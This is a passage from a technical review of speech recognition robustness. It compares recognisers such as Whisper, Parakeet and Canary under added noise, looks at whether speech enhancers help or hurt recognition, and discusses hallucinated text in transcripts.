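| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 5.9% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 26.0 | 19.0 |

Parakeet and Canary are NVIDIA models. HuBERT, like wav2vec 2.0, first learns from audio without transcripts. Canary led a public leaderboard of speech recognisers but came fifth overall in this benchmark. It was close to the best in noise, and its lower rank came mainly from errors on audio with echo or changes in speed and pitch.

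The two noise columns hold weighted scores, so comparing them can mislead. An earlier version of the paper, by Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), gives results for each data set separately. Its columns are labelled as weighted scores, but the numbers appear to be unweighted. For example, the entry for Canary on accented Spanish is 205, the same figure the text gives for the unweighted rise. If so, Whisper large-v2's errors rose by an average of 3.05 points under white noise and 2.25 under background noise on the two English sets, whereas its weighted scores were 2.9 and 3.1, the opposite order. For wav2vec 2.0 large, the unweighted rises were about 26 and 14 points, so the rise under white noise was nearly twice as large, but the weighted scores differ by little more than a third.

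The unweighted figures are more useful to a developer who wants to know how many words a user will lose. The weighted figures were designed for rankings that cover many unrelated kinds of damage, and they are more useful there, though they can still mislead. Canary's 205 points on accented Spanish became a weighted score of 700 because a quality model rates accented speech as good, and this one result dominates Canary's Spanish average.

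### Model size or training data?

Shah and colleagues fitted one line to degradation against the number of parameters and another to degradation against hours of training audio. Larger models held up better, while more data made only a minor difference. They note that this runs somewhat counter to the usual view, which credits Whisper's robustness to its data. The unweighted LibriSpeech results in the 2024 version allow a rough check:

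| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training hours | Rise under background noise | Rise under white noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 680,000 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 680,000 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 680,000 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 680,000 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 | 680,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 1,100 | 64,000 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
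| HuBERT large | 317 | 60,000 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| HuBERT XL | 964 | 60,000 | 11.1 | 16.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 | 60,000 | 9.2 | 17.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 | 960 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

Size clearly matters among the Whisper models, which were all trained on the same data. The smallest lost five times as many points under white noise as the largest. Most of the gain comes before the medium size, and large-v2 did no better than medium in white noise, even though it was trained for longer and with masking.

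Data also matters. Whisper base has a thirteenth as many parameters as HuBERT XL but lost fewer points under both noises. The two wav2vec 2.0 models are the same size, and the one trained on 60,000 hours of audio lost about 11 points fewer under white noise than the one trained on 960. Its developers also trained it on its own transcripts of unlabelled audio, so the extra hours may not explain the whole difference.

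The column of hours also combines audio with and without transcripts. All of Whisper's audio came with text, but people had transcribed only 960 of the 60,000 hours used for HuBERT and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0. Fitting a line to that column weights both kinds of audio equally, which probably hides some of the effect of data.

Radford and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, though without added noise. They trained the same medium-sized model on different shares of Whisper's data and averaged its error over 12 English test sets:

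| Hours of training audio | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The first 50,000 hours of training audio cut the word error rate greatly, and the next 630,000 cut it by one more point. If robustness to noise follows the same curve, the two findings are consistent. Apart from a few trained on 960 hours, the English models whose training hours Shah and colleagues list had at least 55,000, which is where the curve flattens. Parakeet's results are also consistent with this, since it did about as well in noise as Whisper large-v2 after training on a tenth as much data. The benchmark therefore shows that a bigger model helps more than further audio only beyond some tens of thousands of hours, which is a narrower claim than Shah and colleagues make.

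*Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes a smaller version of Whisper that has a copy of the original encoder, frozen during training, and a smaller decoder. In a repeat of Whisper's noise test, the smaller model's errors approached those of the original as the noise grew, especially in pub noise below 10 dB. Most of Whisper's resistance to noise therefore seems to come from the encoder, so the encoder's size may matter more than the decoder's.

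HuBERT is the exception to the rule about size, since its larger version did worse. But its results support another of Shah and colleagues' suggestions, that the training method matters. HuBERT large has the same number of parameters and hours of training audio as the self-trained wav2vec 2.0, and lost about half as many points under white noise. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) also found HuBERT more robust than wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech, using an unusual kind of static. Its software adds a random number to each sample with a fixed probability and leaves the other samples alone, much like the noise "at random time steps" in MultiBench's description. If the speech's RMS equals the noise's standard deviation, a probability of 0.1 gives an SNR of 10 dB.

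The benchmark also compares three ways of producing text. A sequence-to-sequence model, such as Whisper, uses a decoder to write the whole transcript with access to all the audio. A CTC model, such as wav2vec 2.0, labels each short stretch of audio and then merges the labels. An RNN-T model works through the audio in order, taking account of the text it has already produced. Shah and colleagues found RNN-T models the most robust to ordinary damage and CTC models the least, but many of their CTC models were wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which had little transcribed speech to learn from. The Parakeet models allow a fairer comparison because NVIDIA trained RNN-T and CTC versions on the same number of hours. At 1.1 billion parameters, the RNN-T version lost 1.8 points under white noise and the CTC version lost 3.3. At 600 million parameters, they lost 3.0 and 3.4. In background noise, the two designs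 differed by less than half a point at either size.

### Noise in other languages

Most of these results are for English, but Katkov and colleagues also tested recognisers in Italian and German. Besides Whisper, they tested QuartzNet, a compact convolutional network, and models built on the Conformer, which combines convolution with the attention mechanism that Whisper uses. They ran published models unmodified, without cleaning the audio, and computed word error rates over a range of SNRs. They also reported confidence intervals, which few of the other tests described here do, and calculated them by repeatedly resampling the test clips.

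They also measured how much of the speech remained audible by calculating the glimpse proportion, the share of cells in a spectrogram-like table where the speech stands out from the noise. At a very low SNR, few such cells remain, so a recogniser that fails there may have had almost no audible speech to process. If it fails while many cells are still audible, the recogniser itself is more likely to be the cause.

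As in Speech Robust Bench, larger models generally did best, but even they were sensitive to changes in speed and pitch. Surprisingly, the models were more stable in Italian and German than in English. Katkov and colleagues suggest this may be because Italian and German spelling corresponds more regularly to sounds.

The 2024 results from Shah and colleagues suggest the opposite for German. White noise raised Whisper large-v2's errors on audiobooks by 6.5 points in German and 3.5 in English. For Whisper base the rises were 26.3 and 11.0. One simple explanation is Whisper's training data. Only 117,000 of its 680,000 hours were non-English speech transcribed in the original language, spread over 96 languages. (Another 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English translations.) Radford and colleagues estimated that Whisper's error in a language halves with every sixteenfold increase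 in training audio for it. Katkov and colleagues tested different models on sentences read by volunteers, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do cast doubt on the spelling hypothesis as a general rule.

### Noise in the pauses

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents WildASR, a test that damages recordings in one way at a time so that developers can see which damage causes which errors. It covers seven recognisers and four languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean). All the speech comes from real people because, Tay and colleagues argue, synthetic voices lack hesitations and slurred words, which makes recognisers look better than they are.

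The acoustic part of WildASR covers five kinds of damage: echo, distance from the microphone, telephone compression, clipping and noise gaps. It has no test with steady noise underneath the speech. For noise gaps, the software inserts three or five bursts of artificial noise between stretches of speech, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long. This adds between 0.6 and 2 seconds to the clip and leaves every word intact. Clipping flattens the loudest 40% of the signal's values to imitate a recorder with the volume set too high.

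These are the average error rates of the seven systems, counted in words for English and in characters for the other languages:

| Language | Read speech, original | Read, noise gaps | Read, clipped | Conversation, original | Conversation, noise gaps | Conversation, clipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.1% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 19.9% | 87.6% | 30.6% |
| Chinese | 7.8% | 13.2% | 17.9% | 14.6% | 24.9% | 37.3% |
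| Japanese | 5.1% | 10.0% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 138.7% | 52.0% |
| Korean | 5.9% | 12.8% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 140.5% | 46.6% |

The noise gaps did moderate harm on read speech, less than clipping in every language, but severe harm on conversation in three of the four languages. An error rate above 100% means that the systems added a lot of text that nobody spoke. An average over seven systems can't show whether all of them did this or only one or two, and a single system that repeats a phrase hundreds of times could account for much of the figure.

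An SNR would be a poor measure of this damage because the speech itself contains no added noise, and the noise level computed over the whole clip would be mild. Ordinary noise tests can't detect the weakness either, because they spread the noise evenly over the speech and the pauses.

Tay and colleagues also recommend looking beyond the average error. As the damage increases, they track the 90th percentile of the error, which the worst tenth of clips exceed, and look for the point where it starts to climb steeply. A recogniser's average error can still be low well past that point.

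### The newest models at 10 dB

By August 2026, moderate static was almost no longer a problem for the best open recognisers. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on recordings from the European Parliament, including Whisper large-v3, NVIDIA's Parakeet and Canary-Qwen, Cohere Transcribe, Qwen3-ASR and Voxtral. They report that white noise at an SNR of 10 dB had little effect on the overall word error rate. At that level, the Aurora-2 recogniser trained on clean speech had missed a third of the digits, even though its vocabulary was only 11 words.

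The finding is a remark in an appendix, without error rates for each model. Lebryk and colleagues report only the 10 dB results, although the software could also add noise at 20, 5 and 0 dB, so it is still unclear at what noise level these models' errors start to increase. Speech Robust Bench averages its main scores over four noise levels, and its newest models date from before 2025.

A small change in the word error rate can matter to software that uses the transcript. *SQuTR* (2026) describes a test of spoken search queries in clean audio and at three noise levels. The search results got steadily worse as the noise increased, in much the same way for recognisers of different sizes and designs.

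Lebryk and colleagues added the noise for another reason. They suspected that some recognisers had learned the peculiarities of public test sets, and the official transcripts of the parliamentary recordings gave them a way to check. About 3% of the words in those transcripts involve a mistake. Many transcripts leave out an audible "thank you, Mr President" at the start of a speech. The six models with the lowest error rates (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of these mistakes, while the other five, all at 6.5% or above, reproduced at most 10%. The best scores therefore came partly from matching mistakes in the transcripts.

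White noise stopped some models from reproducing mistakes in the reference transcripts. Canary-Qwen reproduced 22% of them on the original recordings and 3% at 10 dB, and Parakeet went from 17% to 4%. Cohere's model stayed at 29%. When a model stops reproducing these mistakes and writes down what the speaker said, the test marks it as wrong. For Canary-Qwen this would add about 0.6 points to the error rate (19% of 3%), even if it recognised the speech as well as before. That is small next to the damage that noise did to wav2vec 2.0, but as large as many of the gaps between today's leading models. A robustness test made by adding noise to a public test set can therefore rank two good models in the wrong order.

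In the same study, Lebryk and colleagues replaced each spoken number in the recordings with silence and checked whether the model still wrote the correct number. On LibriSpeech, the top models did so about 40% of the time. On parliamentary speeches from the public test set, Cohere's model recovered 18.5% of the silenced numbers, compared with 7.4% in speeches from June 2026, which were too new to be in any model's training data. The surrounding words sometimes reveal a number, so some recovery is legitimate. The extra recovery on the old recordings suggests that the model also used cues specific to the test set. A structured-drop test on well-known recordings would count this extra recovery as robustness to gaps.

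## Cleaning the audio before recognition

The large recognisers in the tests above received noisy audio directly. A developer can also first run the audio through a speech enhancer, a program that takes a noisy recording and returns a cleaner one. Researchers disagree about whether this improves recognition.

The argument for cleaning dates back to spectral subtraction in 1979. Developers trained early recognisers on clean recordings, so removing noise should make speech more like the training data. Neural enhancers remove noise far better than the methods of 1979, and their output can sound almost free of it. The argument against cleaning is that recognisers now trained on noisy speech can cope with noise, but their training included few of the distortions that enhancers introduce. An early sign of this problem came from Aurora-4 tests by Geiger and colleagues, in which cleaning only the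 test sentences raised a network's errors.

### Leftover noise and artifacts

An enhancer makes two kinds of error. It leaves some of the noise in, and it damages the speech or adds sounds of its own. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad Are Artifacts?*, separated the two mathematically. They looked for the combination of the clean speech and the noise, scaled and slightly delayed as needed, that came closest to the enhancer's output. This splits the output into three parts:

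ŝ = s_target + e_noise + e_artif

Here s_target is the part that matches the clean speech, e_noise is the leftover noise, and e_artif, the artifact, is whatever no combination of the speech and the noise can reproduce.

Suppose a recording has three samples. The speech is (4, 0, 0) and the noise is (0, 2, 0), so the microphone records (4, 2, 0). If the enhancer returns (3, 0.5, 1), the speech part is (3, 0, 0), the leftover noise is (0, 0.5, 0) and the artifact is (0, 0, 1). If an enhancer removes a faint *s* along with the hiss, the gap is also an artifact, because no scaled copy of the speech has that gap.

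Iwamoto and colleagues measured how much leftover noise and artifacts from a neural enhancer each affect speech recognition. They mixed 5,000 newspaper sentences with CHiME-3 noise at 0 dB, added simulated echo and ran the enhancer on the result. They then multiplied each type of error by a factor between 0 and 1.5, recombined the parts and transcribed the audio with a recogniser trained on noisy speech. Reducing the artifacts cut the word error rate greatly, while reducing the leftover noise made little difference. The experiment requires separate recordings of the speech and the noise, so it works only on artificial mixtures.

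It does suggest a remedy that works on any recording, which is to mix some of the original noisy audio back in. In the example, equal parts of the original and the enhanced audio give (3.5, 1.25, 0.5). The leftover noise has more than doubled but the artifact has halved. Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, give the error rates for this method, using 40% original audio:

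| Audio | Artificial mixtures at 0 dB | Real CHiME-3 recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy original | 15.9% | 28.7% |
| Enhanced | 16.6% | 31.7% |
| Enhanced, with the original mixed back in | 13.0% | 22.5% |

The enhanced mixtures had an SNR of 17.7 dB, counting only leftover noise. Mixing the original audio back in lowered the SNR to 6.8 dB, but the recogniser made fewer errors. Ochiai and colleagues got almost the same improvement by training the enhancer with a penalty that gave artifacts extra weight (13.0% on the mixtures and 22.3% on the real recordings).

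They also trained the recogniser on enhanced speech. Its errors on the mixtures were:

| Test audio | Trained on noisy speech | Trained on enhanced speech | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy | 15.9% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| Enhanced | 16.6% | 12.9% | 13.7% |
| Enhanced, with the original mixed back in | 13.0% | 12.9% | 12.3% |

A recogniser trained only on one enhancer's output did well on that output, but its error on another enhancer's output was 22.8% because it had learned to cope with only the first enhancer's artifacts. *Bridging the Gap Between Monaural Speech Enhancement and Recognition* (2019) reports more success with recognisers trained to tolerate distortion in general, which could also work with enhancers not used in their training.

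These recognisers were small by current standards. Larger ones handle noise better, but artifacts from cleaning can still raise their error. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?*, tested a recogniser built on WavLM, a network pre-trained on a huge amount of speech and noise. On real CHiME-4 recordings, its error was 4.8% without cleaning and 9.4% with it.

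### Medical speech and four recognisers

The broadest recent test of cleaning came in December 2025 from EkaCare, an Indian company that makes software for writing up medical consultations. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, used 500 recordings, mostly in English, in which the company's employees acted out consultations. They added three kinds of noise at three strengths each:

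- Background noise from hospitals, such as ventilation, equipment and distant conversations, at 50, 30 and 10 dB.
- Short noises such as beeps and slamming doors, at the same three SNRs.
- White noise at fixed amplitudes of 0.001, 0.009 and 0.017.

Including the original recordings, there were ten conditions. Four recognisers transcribed every recording with and without cleaning: Whisper large-v3, NVIDIA's Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and EkaCare's own Parrotlet-a. The enhancer was MetricGAN+, a neural network that multiplies each cell of the spectrogram by a factor it computes. Its developers trained it to raise PESQ, the sound-quality score.

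Chondhekar and colleagues scored the transcripts with what they call semantic word error rate. This is the ordinary word error rate, calculated after software has standardised the spelling of units, numbers, symbols and contractions, so that "5mg" and "five mg" match. It does not compare meanings, despite its name.

Cleaning raised this error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The mean rise was 7.8 points and the median 3.3. Even on the original recordings, with no added noise, cleaning cost each recogniser between 1.3 and 3.2 points. At the strongest level of each noise, the error rates before and after cleaning were:

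| Recogniser | Background noise | Short noises | White noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% → 25.8% | 8.0% → 17.7% | 16.2% → 51.1% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% → 16.8% | 10.1% → 13.3% | 15.6% → 27.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% → 12.3% | 6.4% → 9.5% | 11.2% → 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% → 9.2% | 3.5% → 6.9% | 7.7% → 22.5% |

Gemini's error rate rose the most, from 11.2% to 57.8%. Of the four models, it was the second most accurate on white noise before cleaning and the least accurate after it. Chondhekar and colleagues do not split the errors into substituted, deleted and inserted words, so it is unclear whether Gemini left speech out or added text that nobody spoke. Parrotlet-a reuses Whisper's encoder, but its error rate on white noise rose by less than half as many points as Whisper's, so its medical training or its different decoder probably protected it somewhat.

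White noise did the most harm after cleaning, a mean of 16 points compared with 4 for background noise and 3 for short noises. One likely reason is that developers usually train this version of MetricGAN+ on recordings of everyday noise, such as restaurants and living rooms, which differ from a steady hiss. The noise amplitudes are also fixed, so an amplitude of 0.017 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 dB for speech with an RMS of 0.05 but only about 1 dB for speech with an RMS of 0.02.

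The result is consistent, but the 40 combinations are not independent tests because they share the same speech and, more importantly, the same enhancer. Chondhekar and colleagues conclude only that developers should not apply this kind of cleaning by default.

### SAM-Audio and Whisper

A stronger enhancer might do better than MetricGAN+. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) tested SAM-Audio, a Meta model that isolates whatever sound the user describes in text. They used it to isolate the speech in 929 clips from Bengali YouTube channels, mainly travel vlogs, and in 824 noisy English clips. Five sizes of Whisper then transcribed both the original and the separated audio.

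Errors rose in all ten comparisons. On the Bengali clips, Whisper large-v3's word error rate rose from 65.8% to 77.4% and its character error rate from 24.1% to 34.7%. On the English clips, Whisper base's error rate rose from 10.5% to 21.7%, although the separated audio was closer to the clean recordings for 72% of the clips, as measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio.

Several of the ten comparisons are weak evidence. The four smaller Whisper models had error rates above 100% on Bengali even before separation. On English, large-v3 had an error rate of 119% on the same clips on which the far smaller base model had 10.5%, which suggests a fault in the set-up. That leaves large-v3 on Bengali, and tiny, base and medium on English, where errors rose by 9 to 12 points. Islam and colleagues also used only the smallest SAM-Audio, and did not use the option to generate several candidates and pick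 the best.

*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result, without figures, for a system that processes recordings from body-worn cameras. In preliminary trials, neural cleaning consistently increased transcription errors. The developers still used it to work out who was speaking, but sent the recogniser audio with only its loudness adjusted.

### The choice of enhancer and its strength

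How much of this is the fault of MetricGAN+ and SAM-Audio in particular? Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, compared six enhancers on the same noisy English sentences, at SNRs from −7.5 to 17.5 dB, with Whisper large-v3 as the recogniser:

| Audio | PESQ (higher is better) | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy original | 1.61 | 6.5% |
| MossFormerGAN | 2.95 | 6.1% |
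| FRCRN | 2.73 | 6.8% |
| MeanFlowSE | 2.43 | 8.3% |
| FlowSE | 2.65 | 8.8% |
| MetricGAN+ | 2.77 | 10.6% |
| Simple masking | 2.12 | 12.1% |

All six enhancers improved speech quality as estimated by PESQ, but only MossFormerGAN lowered Whisper's error, and only by half a point. MetricGAN+ had the second-best PESQ score and the second-worst error. The EkaCare result therefore overstates the harm from a good enhancer, although most of the six did increase the error.

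Huo and colleagues also varied the strength of the cleaning. FRCRN and MossFormerGAN both in effect multiply each spectrogram cell by a factor A, which Huo and colleagues replaced with A^α. The enhancer works at full strength at α = 1, reduces a 20 dB cut to 5 dB at α = 0.25, and does nothing at α = 0.

With FRCRN, wav2vec 2.0 did best near full strength, where its error fell from 17.1% to 10.2%. Whisper did best at a strength of α = 0.25, where its error fell from 6.4% to 5.6%, but its error rose to 6.5% at full strength. On audio with simulated echo and recorded noise from public places, no strength reduced Whisper's error, and full strength raised it by almost two percentage points. The best values of α were chosen using the test sentences, so gains on new audio are likely to be slightly smaller.

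### When cleaning still helps

Cleaning helps most when the recogniser copes badly with noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, tested Whisper, Parakeet and a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on audiobooks. They trained the enhancer on one collection of noisy speech, VoiceBank-DEMAND. They then tested it on other recordings from the same collection and on real ones from CHiME-4:

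| Test audio | Whisper | Parakeet | wav2vec 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VoiceBank-DEMAND, noisy | 3.1% | 2.2% | 11.4% |
| VoiceBank-DEMAND, enhanced | 2.3% | 1.5% | 8.1% |
| CHiME-4, noisy | 6.5% | 6.2% | 42.2% |
| CHiME-4, enhanced | 15.8% | 14.7% | 30.9% |
| CHiME-4, mixed by confidence | 5.9% | 5.6% | 24.0% |

On audio like the enhancer's training data, cleaning helped even the strong recognisers. On CHiME-4, cleaning more than doubled the strong recognisers' errors but cut wav2vec 2.0's by a quarter. A developer who tested only on VoiceBank-DEMAND would have wrongly concluded that cleaning helps Whisper. Testing on simulated CHiME-4 recordings would have understated the harm, since cleaning raised Whisper's error there only from 5.4% to 8.0%.

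The last row comes from a refined way of mixing the original audio back in. The recogniser transcribes both versions and reports its confidence in each, and the share of noisy audio in the mixture is

w = c_noisy / (c_noisy + c_enhanced)

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the mixture is 60% noisy audio. The recogniser then transcribes the mixture, so it has to run three times. Choosing the version with the higher confidence was worse (7.6% for Whisper on CHiME-4), because the recogniser is sometimes more confident in the worse transcript. Mixing does not always help. With Demucs, a weaker enhancer that raised Whisper's error on the real recordings to 29.7%, the mixture had an error of 6.6%, slightly worse than no cleaning.

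Cleaning can also help if the enhancer is trained on the recogniser's errors instead of on sound quality. Iwamoto and colleagues did this for the WavLM recogniser in 2023, and its error on real CHiME-4 speech fell to 3.9%, compared with 9.4% with the untuned enhancer and 4.8% with no cleaning. The tuned enhancer left in more noise but made fewer artifacts, as the 2022 experiment would predict. Mixing the original audio back in, with no retraining, gave an error of 4.3%. Retraining only the recogniser left the error at 8.8%, although the same approach had worked for Ochiai and colleagues, so it seems less dependable than changing the enhancer.

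Retraining the recogniser can also remove the need for cleaning. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) covers speech that is hard to understand because the speaker has poor control of the muscles used to speak. Cleaning improved the published Whisper model's word recognition, but generally brought no further gain after the researchers fine-tuned the model on such speech.

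At a very low SNR there is more to gain, but the evidence that large recognisers gain it is thin. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) describes tests from −12 to 12 dB in which a small extra network guided the mixing of enhanced and original audio, and this lowered Whisper's overall error compared with noisy audio. With a simpler rule based on the SNR, and Demucs as the enhancer, the error rates were:

| SNR | Whisper base | Whisper large-v3 |
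| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 dB | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| 0 dB | 18.6% | 6.3% |
| −12 dB | 70.3% | 50.6% |

At 12 dB the large model had little room to improve. At −12 dB it had a lot, but it still got half the words wrong after cleaning and mixing.

Unusual noise may be another case. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) compares three enhancers on speech recorded inside an MRI scanner, which is very loud. The audio had already gone through conventional signal processing, and each enhancer was tested on 15 combinations of recogniser and speech collection. RE-USE lowered the error in 11 combinations. PASE lowered it in 5 and raised it in 9, but still reduced the average error by about one point because of a few large improvements.

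Cleaning the audio helps most dependably when it was recorded with several microphones. Beamforming only filters and adds their signals, so it leaves some noise but introduces few artifacts. In the CHiME-4 baselines, using six microphones instead of one halved the error. *Microphone Array Geometry Independent Multi-Talker Distant ASR* (Kamo, Tawara and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the Japanese company NTT entered in CHiME-8. The system selects the best microphones, applies beamforming and passes the result to recognisers built on Whisper and WavLM. Its error was 63% lower than the challenge baseline's, although part of that gain came from better recognisers and better tracking of who was speaking.

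### People and recognisers on enhanced speech

Developers of enhancers often report a recogniser's error rate as evidence that their output is easier to understand. To check whether recognisers are good judges, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe the same audio. They used 30 English recordings, averaging 11 seconds, with noise at −2.5 to 10 dB, and cleaned them with five neural enhancers. Listeners could pause and replay the audio. The word accuracies, including those for the enhancers on which people did best and worst, were:

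| Listener or recogniser | Clean | Noisy | Best enhancer for people | Worst enhancer for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Whisper base, English-only | 97.0% | 85.9% | 82.1% | 68.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

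De Oliveira and colleagues found that every enhancer they used made the speech harder for people to transcribe. People did worst on speech cleaned with SGMSE+, which had the highest score from a program that predicts how good speech sounds. SGMSE+ generates new speech sounds and sometimes produces the wrong ones, which can still be clear and pleasant to hear.

QuartzNet, which was trained without large amounts of noisy speech, did better on the output of every enhancer than on the noisy audio, but cleaning made results worse for Parakeet and the Whisper models, as it did for people. The order of the conditions was also nearly the same for these models as for people, with a rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.43 for QuartzNet. These correlations are rough because they come from only seven conditions and 30 recordings, but the gap is wide.

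A strong recogniser can be too robust to judge an enhancer. Noise lowered people's accuracy by 9.5 points and Parakeet's by only 2. An enhancer that removed all the noise without adding artifacts could therefore help listeners a lot but barely change Parakeet's score, and one that left most of the noise in would score almost as well. Parakeet and Whisper can also infer a masked word from the words around it, so a correct transcript does not prove that the word was audible. Developers need a different measure, or human listeners, to find out how much noise an enhancer leaves behind.

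Whisper also distorted the scores by repeating the same words over and over on some recordings. One transcript had a word accuracy of −2,061%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues counted every negative accuracy as zero. The correlation between people's and the English-only Whisper base model's average accuracy in each condition was 0.99 with that rule and 0.50 without it.

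## Invented text when the audio is poor

Whisper can add a sensible sentence that nobody said, which researchers call a hallucination, as well as repeat words in a loop, as it did in the enhancement tests. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) defines a hallucination as fluent, coherent output unrelated in meaning to the speech, which distinguishes it from a misheard word. The paper puts loops in a separate category, but other researchers count them as hallucinations, so published hallucination rates do not all measure the same thing.

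### Why some recognisers keep writing

Because Whisper's decoder uses its own earlier words as well as the audio, its preference between two candidate words is roughly a product:

odds = (how much better the audio fits one word) × (how much likelier that word is after the previous words)

Suppose the transcript so far reads "thank you for", and "watching" followed those words five times as often as "coming" in the training text. If the speaker clearly says "coming", the audio might match it 1,000 times better than "watching", which makes "coming" 200 times as likely overall. If a slamming door hides the word, or a gap replaces it, the audio matches both equally well and "watching" is five times as likely. The decoder then uses "watching" to choose the next word.

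Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, gives much the same explanation for neural decoders, although they do not literally multiply two numbers. To write nothing, the decoder has to end the transcript at the first step, and Zolkepli considers stopping to be what it does worst. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a similar cause in recognisers built on general language models, whose attention weights are higher for text than for audio.

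A CTC model can label a stretch of audio as blank, which stands for no letter. If every stretch of a noisy clip gets a blank, the transcript is empty. The model does not use its own earlier output, so one wrong label does not lead to a whole wrong sentence. Damaged speech tends to come out with missing letters or garbled words. An RNN-T model, which does use its earlier output, falls between the two designs.

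*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of model on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city sounds. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, compared with 13.52% for a CTC model from NVIDIA. More than half of Whisper's outputs were only the word "so", but 8.5% were longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words). The two models also differ in size and training data, so CTC may not account for the whole gap.

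### What the word error rate hides

Suppose a doctor says "take one tablet after breakfast" and then pauses while a fan runs. Three recognisers might write:

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| take one | 3 deletions | 60% |
| tak one tabl aft breakfas | 4 substitutions | 80% |
| take one tablet after breakfast and two before bed | 4 insertions | 80% |

The second and third transcripts have the same score. The second is visibly damaged, but the third looks correct even though it triples the dose. In a recording of 1,000 words, the four invented words would add only 0.4 percentage points to the error rate. The word error rate is undefined for a clip with no speech, because it is calculated by dividing by the number of spoken words. For these clips, researchers report a hallucination rate, the share for which the recogniser produces any text.

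Frieske and Shi tested how well the word error rate reveals a model's tendency to invent text. They trained one recogniser on 360 hours of audiobooks, and four more on the same speech plus clips paired with the wrong transcripts. On the easier test set, the normal model had an error rate of 7.3%. One of the other four did slightly better, at 7.0%, and the rest had 8.5%, 10.7% and 16.8%. To expose the faulty models, Frieske and Shi added random noise to the start of clips that a model had transcribed well, and counted how many transcripts became fluent but unrelated to the speech.

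### The 2024 audit of Whisper

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first large outside audit of this problem in *Careless Whisper*. They took 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023 they sent each clip to OpenAI's Whisper service twice. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

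"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" reports confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4% of those tested. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. After a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince, it wrote "Thank you for watching!" The true rate was probably higher, because the method compared two transcripts of each clip and missed any invention that appeared in both.

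Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Pauses probably explain much of this difference. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. In a statistical model that included this share, the share predicted invented text, and aphasia was no longer significant at the 5% level.

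By December 2023 only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated Whisper. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev invented nothing on the 187 clips, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison could not establish that, because they had chosen those clips for Whisper's failures on them. Clips on which only another service failed were not in the set. (The makers of *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified Whisper, found no harmful inventions on the same recordings. It did loop on ten of them, which they fixed by deleting words shorter than 50 ms.)

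### Sounds without speech

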